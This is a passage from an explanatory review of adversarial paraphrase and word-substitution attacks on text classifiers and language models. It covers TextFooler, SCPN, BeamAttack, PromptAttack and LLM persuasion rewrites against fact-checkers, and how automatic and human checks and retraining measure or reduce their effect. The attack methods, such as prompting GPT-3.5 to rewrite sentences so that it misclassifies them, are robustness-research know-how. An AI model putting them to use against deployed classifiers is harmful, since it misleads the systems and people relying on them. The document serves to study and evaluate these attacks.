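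The experiment also shows why success rates from different studies are hard to compare. TextFooler's developers had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on Rotten Tomatoes with the same checks, GeneticAttack did slightly better, with success rates of 95.0% versus 91.1% under loose checks and 12.0% versus 10.6% under strict ones. Changing the search method shifted the success rate by only one to four percentage points, compared with about 80 for changing the checks.

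### Automatic scores against human judgments

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) propose a framework for assessing adversarial examples and point out that changing one word can alter a text's meaning, readability and correct label. A score that measures one of these well can measure another poorly.

For example, *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) compared its own attack with TextFooler and with HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradient to choose replacements. Crowd workers judged 50 successful examples from each attack. They rated TextFooler's the most natural and the most similar to the originals, and HotFlip's the least impressive, in line with the automatic scores for similarity and readability. But the paper's own attack preserved the sentiment label best. A tester who chose an attack by its automatic scores would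 have picked TextFooler and got more changed labels than with the paper's own attack.

Even human ratings of similarity can fail to show whether a text has kept its label. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers assessed 200 altered texts from AG, a dataset of news articles in four topics, and 200 from MNLI. The similarity scores averaged 0.86 for AG and 0.89 for MNLI, but when the volunteers labelled the altered texts, they chose the original label only 77% and 84% of the time. Some of this disagreement may have existed before the attack, but the published results don't include the same figure for the unaltered texts.

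The widest gap between automatic and human assessments comes from Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their attack deletes words or replaces them until the classifier's output changes, taking replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it. When the search finds several successful versions of a text, it keeps the one with the highest score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

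On a fact-checking dataset, the attack fooled a RoBERTa classifier almost every time, and the altered texts had an average BLEURT-based score of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges assessed a sample of the fact-checking examples, 96% of which targeted that classifier, and found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical.

Fazla and colleagues offer two explanations. A masked language model suggests words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. Deleting words probably accounts for much of the nonsense. The BLEURT scores are also unfairly high, because the attack used BLEURT to choose its final examples, which were then graded with BLEURT. Choosing the highest-scoring texts favours good ones, but also ones that BLEURT overrates.

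Checking that a replacement has the same part of speech would not solve the problem. Fazla and colleagues took 2,130 examples from several datasets in which the attack had replaced a single word, and 43.8% of them had the same sequence of parts of speech as the original. The 7% figure measures meaning, however, and some of the examples that changed the meaning may have kept their label.

### Language models as judges

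Unlike the other checks, a large language model can read the altered text and choose a label. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for this. The paper's attack replaces words with synonyms and is meant for attackers who can run the classifier only a limited number of times and see only its final answer.

GPT-4o labelled the original and altered texts and judged whether it could fully understand the altered ones. The table gives the results for attacks on BERT, along with two automatic scores: similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder and perplexity from the language model GPT-2.

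| Dataset | Similarity | Perplexity | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o gives altered text the original label | Altered text fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 0.85 | 209 | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG news topics | 0.85 | 293 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.93 | 105 | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB reviews | 0.97 | 90 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

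The altered texts from Rotten Tomatoes and AG have the same average similarity to their originals, but GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts and 87.4% of the AG texts. A news article usually has many words that reveal its topic, while a short review may express its opinion in one or two. A similarity threshold that preserves labels in one task can therefore fail to preserve them in another.

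Perplexity was no better at predicting whether a text made sense. The Yelp examples had half the perplexity of the Rotten Tomatoes examples, but GPT-4o classed a smaller share of the Yelp examples as fully understood.

GPT-4o also labelled the originals, so the method used earlier for crowd workers can allow for its mistakes too. If GPT-4o labels altered reviews as accurately as it labelled the Rotten Tomatoes originals (91.5%), about 30% of the successful attacks on these short reviews changed the correct label.

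Human volunteers gave similar results. Guo and colleagues had ten people label 50 altered texts from each of two datasets, and the volunteers chose the original label 70.4% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 90.6% on IMDB. These were not the same texts that GPT-4o had judged, because the attack was allowed more classifier runs when producing them. GPT-4o and the volunteers agreed on which of the five attacks preserved the label best and which worst, but not on the order of the other three.

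This agreement supports using a language model to estimate how many labels an attack changes. But a filter has to be right about each example, and matching averages don't show that GPT-4o is. It could accept some bad texts, reject as many good ones, and still get the right total.

This kind of attack can also fool language models. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 71.68% on Rotten Tomatoes against a model in the GPT-4o family. They designed those texts to fool that model, so it should do better on texts meant for BERT. But if a language model used as the judge shares a weakness with the classifier, it will reject the examples that reveal that weakness. A tester assessing a language model also can't use the same model to decide which of its changed answers are errors.

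### Retraining on the paraphrases

The simplest way to fix errors found through paraphrasing is to paraphrase the training sentences, give each paraphrase its original's label, and retrain the classifier on the enlarged set. Iyyer and colleagues did this for their LSTM classifiers with SCPN and with NMT-BT. In each row below, the same system produced the paraphrases for both training and attack.

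| System and dataset | Broken before | Broken after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN, SST | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| NMT-BT, SST | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| SCPN, SICK | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| NMT-BT, SICK | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

Retraining with SCPN's paraphrases reduced the broken rate by a quarter on SST and by about two fifths on SICK, and barely changed accuracy. NMT-BT's paraphrases helped on SICK but not on SST, which Iyyer and colleagues attribute to the paraphrases' lack of syntactic variety. They also caution that the attack used the same templates as the training paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers would be robust to other structures.

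Huang and Chang ran a somewhat harder test, because they trained on paraphrases from SynPG but attacked with SCPN. They added four paraphrases of each training example, then tried five SCPN paraphrases of each test example. Besides SST-2 and RTE, they used MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Dataset | Broken before | Broken after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
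|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 46.7% | 39.6% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
| MRPC | 52.8% | 35.5% | 84.1% | 80.1% |
| RTE | 58.3% | 33.9% | 63.2% | 60.7% |

The protection carried over from one paraphraser to another, but accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4 points. Huang and Chang call this "slightly worse", though on SST-2 the error rate rose from 8.1% to 11.1%. A less accurate classifier also has fewer correct answers that a paraphrase can break. If only examples that the classifier first got right count as broken, subtracting the broken share from the accuracy gives the share it got right in every wording. That share rose from 45.2% to 49.3% on SST-2 and from 4.9% to 26.8% on RTE, so retraining still helped overall when the attacker could choose the wording.

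Ribeiro and colleagues retrained models with replacement rules instead of free paraphrases. They kept only the rules that at least 20 of their 26 experts had accepted, which left 16 for sentiment and four for questions about pictures. They then applied the same rules to validation examples that the original model had answered correctly. The error rate on these altered examples fell from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment and from 12.6% to 1.4% for the picture questions. The error rate on the unaltered validation examples changed by about one point, no more than it would after retraining with a different random starting point.

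Morris and colleagues found no such benefit from training on synonym attacks. From the 9,595 Rotten Tomatoes training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to the training data and trained BERT five times on each version, because results vary from one run to the next. When they attacked the retrained models, they found no significant change in robustness with either set. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered test accuracy and TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

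TextFooler's developers had earlier reported that training on its examples improved robustness. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suggest that the earlier result may have come from comparing only one model of each kind.

The type of attack may explain why retraining helped in some studies and not in this one. SCPN's templates and Ribeiro's rules are fixed in advance, so a classifier can learn to handle them. TextFooler searches for new weaknesses in whichever classifier it is attacking, so if retraining fixes some, it may find others. The strict examples also made up less than 9% of the training set, and a larger number might have had more effect.

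### The effect of wrong labels

Retraining assumes that every paraphrase has the same correct label as its original. If SCPN drops the negation from a negative review, the classifier receives a favourable sentence labelled "negative". If SCPN drops the mention of a waterfall from an entailment premise, the classifier learns that a premise without a waterfall entails a statement about one. Enough examples like these would train the classifier to give less weight to negations and details.

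Wrong labels may partly explain why the classifiers trained with SynPG were less accurate, since workers had rated nearly a quarter of its output as not being paraphrases. Training only on paraphrases that fooled the classifier makes the problem worse, because more of these have changed labels. Iyyer and colleagues paraphrased the whole training set and did not select the paraphrases that fooled the classifier, which may have helped keep accuracy steady. Giving the paraphrases less weight than the original sentences would limit the damage from wrong labels, but they did not try this.

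Wrong labels can also make retraining look more successful than it is. When a paraphrase changes the correct label and the classifier changes its answer to match, that correct answer counts as an error in the broken rate. If the classifier keeps its old answer after retraining, the broken rate improves even though the answer is now wrong.

This effect could be large for SCPN. On SST, the earlier correction for validity lowered its broken rate by about 9.6 points, and retraining lowered it by 10.4. On SICK, the correction lowered it by about 7.5 points and retraining by 14. At most, nearly all of the improvement from retraining on SST and about half of that on SICK could have come from the classifier keeping answers that were no longer correct.

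That extreme is unlikely, because retraining should help with sound paraphrases too. To measure how much it helped, people would have to label both the examples that stayed broken after retraining and those that did not, but Iyyer and colleagues give only one validity figure for each system and dataset. Replacement rules make this kind of review more practical, because an expert can assess a rule once, from a sample of the sentences it changes, and the developer can then apply it to the whole training set.

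## Do paraphrases written by large language models fail less often, and do they still change predictions?

To get a paraphrase from a large language model, a tester gives it the sentence and a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. The model paraphrases the English directly, so it avoids ambiguities in a pivot language, such as the French "son frère".

A tester can also set conditions in the prompt, such as the same meaning, a similar length or an informal tone, and add examples of good paraphrases. SCPN accepts only one condition, the syntactic template, and plain back-translation accepts none. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used one of the simplest prompts. They asked Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, to rephrase a sentence "while preserving its original meaning".

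A model asked for a paraphrase may write a fluent sentence that changes the meaning. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for paraphrases. Their prompt included an example that turns "The senator voted for the amendment in 2019" into "In 2019, the senator supported the amendment." Both sentences are good English, but the paraphrase doesn't entail that the senator voted, because a senator can support an amendment without voting for it.

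### What people found when they checked

If language models write good English, bad grammar should now be rare and changes of meaning should be the main problem. The human ratings give more evidence about meaning than about grammar.

The best figure for grammar comes from *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023). The study used a T5 model trained specifically to paraphrase, which needs neither translation nor a prompt. The model wrote three versions of each premise and hypothesis in 2,400 entailment pairs, 14,400 sentences in all. In a manual check of 100 sentence pairs, fewer than 8% of the sentences had a grammatical error. One error turned the headline "British servicemen detained" into "British servicemen detained by British servicemen detained". The check covered only pairs with at least one valid paraphrase, which may have kept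 the figure low. In the SCPN study, at least 19.3% of the ratings were for bad grammar, but the sentences and judges were different.

Verma and colleagues then discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, which left 2,449. Crowd workers judged whether each one was grammatical and scored its similarity in meaning from 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 75. 1,350 passed both tests, and the other 45% failed at least one. Removing the near-copies first probably raised the failure rate. NMT-BT also did worse when Iyyer and colleagues made its output more varied.

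A sentence the workers approved could still change the label. The approved sentences produced 1,178 reworded pairs, and Verma and colleagues removed 52 of them (4%) because the original label might no longer be correct.

Arakelyan and colleagues report a much better result. Two annotators compared 100 of Flan-T5-XL's paraphrases with the originals and found 99% equivalent. But these paraphrases had already passed a two-way entailment check, and Flan-T5-XL kept generating until five versions of each sentence passed. The 1% failure rate is therefore for the model and the filter together, and the model's own rate could be much higher.

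The reported agreement between the annotators, a kappa of 0.94, is also puzzling. If both called the same 99 of the 100 pairs equivalent, kappa can only be 1 (if they agreed about the last pair) or 0 (if they did not).

### An audit of persuasive rewrites

The most detailed audit of a prompted model's output comes from fact-checking, where a classifier receives a claim, usually with evidence, and decides whether the claim is true or false. Leite and colleagues had Qwen rewrite claims using 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to authority and vague wording, without changing the facts. These rewrites are not pure paraphrases, because they could add emphasis or a distraction as long as they didn't change whether the claim was true.

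A trained annotator labelled 690 rewrites, 30 for each technique, as "true", "false" or "not enough information". The annotator saw the evidence but not the original claim. Leite's team excluded eight techniques because at most 80% of their rewrites kept the original label. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the results for each technique.

| Rewrites | Kept the label | Reversed it | Not enough information |
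|---|---|---|---|
| 15 techniques kept (450 rewrites) | 90.2% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| 8 techniques excluded (240 rewrites) | 41.3% | 3.3% | 55.4% |
| All 23 techniques (690 rewrites) | 73.2% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The 90.22% figure for the 15 techniques is probably a little too high, because the same rewrites were used to choose the techniques and to measure them. With only 30 rewrites for each technique, a rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so luck helped decide which techniques passed. On the other hand, the audit did not include unaltered claims, so some of the failures may be ordinary disagreements between the annotator and the dataset.

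Of the 185 rewrites that failed, 170 could no longer be checked and only 15 had reversed their label. Counting only the reversals would have given a failure rate of 2% instead of 27%. The rate also varied widely with the instruction. Repetition kept the label in 29 of 30 rewrites, while appeals to fear kept it in only two, although the same model wrote both and the prompt always asked for the same facts.

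Neither the audit nor the human check of Flan-T5-XL's output included grammar ratings, so they can't show that prompted models seldom write ungrammatical sentences, though this is plausible. They do show that some paraphrases still change the meaning or the label, and how often this happens depends heavily on the prompt and the filtering. None of these checks included a human comparison of a language model's paraphrases with those from SCPN or back-translation for the same sentences, so they can't establish that prompted models fail less often.

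### Safer paraphrases may be easier ones

A paraphraser can avoid mistakes by changing very little, but its paraphrases are then a weaker test. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* compares paraphrases written by people with those written by machines. Its dataset, ParaNLU, has 1,000 reasoning problems. Most of them, like the earlier one about the grocery discount, require a classifier to decide whether new information makes a conclusion more or less likely.

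The machine paraphrases came from GPT-3, prompted with ten examples, and from a model trained to paraphrase. One of the researchers checked whether each paraphrase, human or machine, kept the label. The study reports that 7,295 machine paraphrases passed but not how many failed.

The machine paraphrases were closer to the originals than the human ones were. In the SNLI-based problems, their average difference in wording was 24.1 on a 100-point scale, compared with 34.4 for human paraphrases. The difference in sentence structure was 18.5, compared with 24.6. A RoBERTa classifier also gave more consistent results on the machine paraphrases in three of the four parts of the dataset. Unlike the people, who had seen the whole problem, the machines had received only the sentence to reword, which limited how far they could safely depart from it.

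All of these paraphrases had passed the same check, so bad paraphrases don't explain the difference. A tester who uses only a language model's paraphrases may therefore overestimate how well a classifier handles rewording.

### Changed answers and average accuracy

A classifier can change many of its answers without becoming less accurate. The table shows how three classifiers did on the 1,126 reworded pairs that Verma and colleagues kept, each labelled "entailed" or "not entailed".

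| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewordings | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% |

Rewording made BERT slightly more accurate, yet it changed nearly one in ten of the model's answers. For RoBERTa, Verma's team also reports that rewording changed 5.5% of its correct answers and 20.9% of its wrong ones. This means about 52 correct answers became wrong and 38 wrong answers became correct. Accuracy fell by only 14 answers, or 1.2 points, although 90 answers changed.

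Each pair has a single rewording, so these rates also avoid the problem with "at least one of ten". For these three classifiers, the rates are 3.6 to 5 points higher when both the premise and the hypothesis are reworded.

ParaNLU has about eight human paraphrases of each problem, which allows a more general measure called paraphrastic consistency. It is the probability that a classifier gets two paraphrases of the same problem either both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the classifier gets right, then

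P_C = average over problems of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

Two classifiers can each label 80% of all paraphrases correctly and still differ in consistency. A classifier that gets every version right for 80% of the problems and every version wrong for the rest has a consistency of 1. Another might get exactly four out of five versions of every problem right, which gives a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and means that all its errors depend on the wording.

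The next table gives results on human paraphrases of the problems based on SNLI. The researchers chose problems across the full range of difficulty for RoBERTa, and these figures correct for that choice.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores most word order) | 52.6% | 80.9% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 60.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-3 (small version) | 51.3% | 88.0% |
| DeBERTa | 80.5% | 84.1% |
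| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% |

GPT-3 was almost as consistent as RoBERTa but hardly more accurate than guessing. Consistency is only informative alongside accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent. The researchers found that RoBERTa behaved much like such a classifier when they trained it on 5% of the data or less. With more training, it became more accurate and less consistent.

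Given two wordings of the same problem, the fully trained RoBERTa got one right and the other wrong 9.9% of the time. This figure includes pairs in which a paraphrase is compared with itself, so the rate for two different paraphrases is probably closer to 11%.

By the same figures, about 38% of the variance in RoBERTa's correctness comes from wording, and the rest comes from differences between problems. The total variance is 0.846 × 0.154 = 0.130, and the part due to wording is (1 − 0.901)/2 = 0.0495. When a test has only one wording per problem, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the classifier failed to understand the sentence or failed to solve the problem.

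### Rewording as an attack

Arakelyan and colleagues had Flan-T5-XL reword each hypothesis five times and counted how often at least one rewording changed a correct answer. They tested six pretrained classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI. The rate ranged from 11.5% to 16.8% on MNLI, averaging 12.9%, and from 13.4% to 23.7% on SNLI, which the classifiers had not seen in training. SCPN changed the prediction for a third of all SICK examples, but it had ten attempts, reworded the premise and was tested on a much weaker classifier.

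Unlike the earlier results, these reveal an error even if the paraphrase is bad, because the two-way entailment check used the same classifier that was under attack. If the classifier predicts that premise A entails hypothesis B and that B entails its paraphrase B', it should also predict that A entails B'. Otherwise its predictions are inconsistent, whatever B' means. The argument is a little weaker if entailment only requires the hypothesis to be "most likely true", because small doubts can add up over two steps.

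Rates were much higher on ANLI, a dataset built from examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. They reached 57.5%, but the classifiers' accuracy there was only 27% to 53% with three possible labels, so many of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new wording could easily change. Arakelyan's team also says that more than half of the changed answers on MNLI went to the logical opposite, such as from entailment to contradiction. That share is too high because their stricter measure also counts any change on neutral examples, which have no opposite.

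In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had a language model attack itself. Their method, PromptAttack, gives the model a sentence and its correct label, with instructions to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning but "should be classified as" something else. The prompt also includes instructions for making the change, such as paraphrasing the sentence or altering its syntax. Some prompts include five examples.

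The table shows how often GPT-3.5 changed a correct answer. The combined attack tries nine instructions, including ones that add typing errors or meaningless text, and succeeds if any of them works.

| Instruction | SST-2 | SST-2, with examples | MNLI | MNLI, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 10.4% | 39.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Change the syntax | 17.6% | 48.9% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| All nine combined | 56.0% | 75.2% | 44.0% | 46.0% |

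The two conditions in the prompt conflict. If the meaning stays the same, the correct label should too, so a model may meet the second condition by changing the sentiment. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues filtered the paraphrases with BERTScore, which matches each word in one sentence with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. Like TextFooler's similarity check, it can miss a reversal of meaning. The rise from 10.4% to 39.2% on SST-2 could mean that the examples taught GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases that it misclassifies or to write reviews with a different sentiment, and only human labels could show which.

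Leite and colleagues directly compare back-translation with paraphrasing by a large language model, but only for the effect on accuracy. They translated the same claims into German and back, and also had Qwen paraphrase them. The classifiers were trained on one of two fact-checking datasets, FEVER, which has short claims, or FEVEROUS, which has longer ones, and were given the correct evidence. The last two columns cover the 15 persuasion techniques that passed the audit. The first shows the average over all 15, and the second shows the result with the most damaging technique for each claim.

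| Classifier and dataset | Original | Back-translation | Paraphrase | Persuasion, average | Persuasion, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 88.5% | 88.2% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
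| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Qwen's paraphrases lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.8 points, and back-translation lowered it by 0.7 to 2.4. The paraphrases caused the larger drop in five of the six cases. The audit covered neither kind of rewording, so Qwen's wordings may have been harder for the classifiers, or Qwen may have changed the claims more often. As with RoBERTa's 90 changed answers, many predictions could also have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, even though the net drops were small.

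Persuasion lowered accuracy much more, but some of the answers newly marked wrong were not errors. About 10% of the rewrites had not kept their label, mostly because the evidence no longer showed whether the claim was true. The annotator could record this, but the classifiers had to choose "true" or "false". If the classifiers lost credit for all of these rewrites, that would explain about half of the largest average drop in accuracy (17.9 points) and nearly all of the smallest (8.5 points).

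The worst-case results are even harder to interpret. With a failure rate of 9.8%, about 1.5 of each claim's 15 rewrites are bad on average. If failures were independent, about 79% of claims would have at least one bad rewrite. An attacker who picks the most damaging rewrite will often pick a bad one, so the 90.22% measured on a random sample is weak evidence about the rewrites behind the worst-case figures.

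All the classifiers in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Rewording changed the predictions of pretrained classifiers and of language models up to GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, but these results can't be carried over to the much stronger models now in use.

### Wording or chance?

A trained classifier such as RoBERTa always gives the same answer to the same input, so a changed answer must come from the changed wording. A language model may give different answers to the same input, because its output is usually partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Verma and colleagues set GPT-3's temperature to 0, so that it always gave the most probable answer, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The 10.1% of answers that changed therefore did so mainly because of the wording.

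Xu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at its default settings, which leave some randomness in its answers. Suppose a model classifies a borderline review correctly 90% of the time. Two runs on the same review will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If the first run is correct and an attacker submits the review nine more times without changing a word, the chance that the model gets at least one of those wrong is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

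Chance probably affected most of the sentiment examples less than this. When Xu's team asked GPT-3.5 to replace at most two words with synonyms, using a prompt that contained no examples, the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time on SST-2. This is not a proper control, because the filter restored the original sentence whenever a rewording failed its check, and a restored original counts as a failed attack if nobody runs it again.

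The attack's success rate also depends on the classifier's prompt. The same combined attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 37.6% to 74.6% of examples in one part of MNLI, depending on how the prompt described the task and whether it included solved examples. To isolate the effect of a paraphrase, a tester has to keep the prompt fixed and run the original sentence as many times as all the paraphrases combined. If ten runs of the original produce as many different answers as one run of each of ten paraphrases, the rewording has had no measurable effect.
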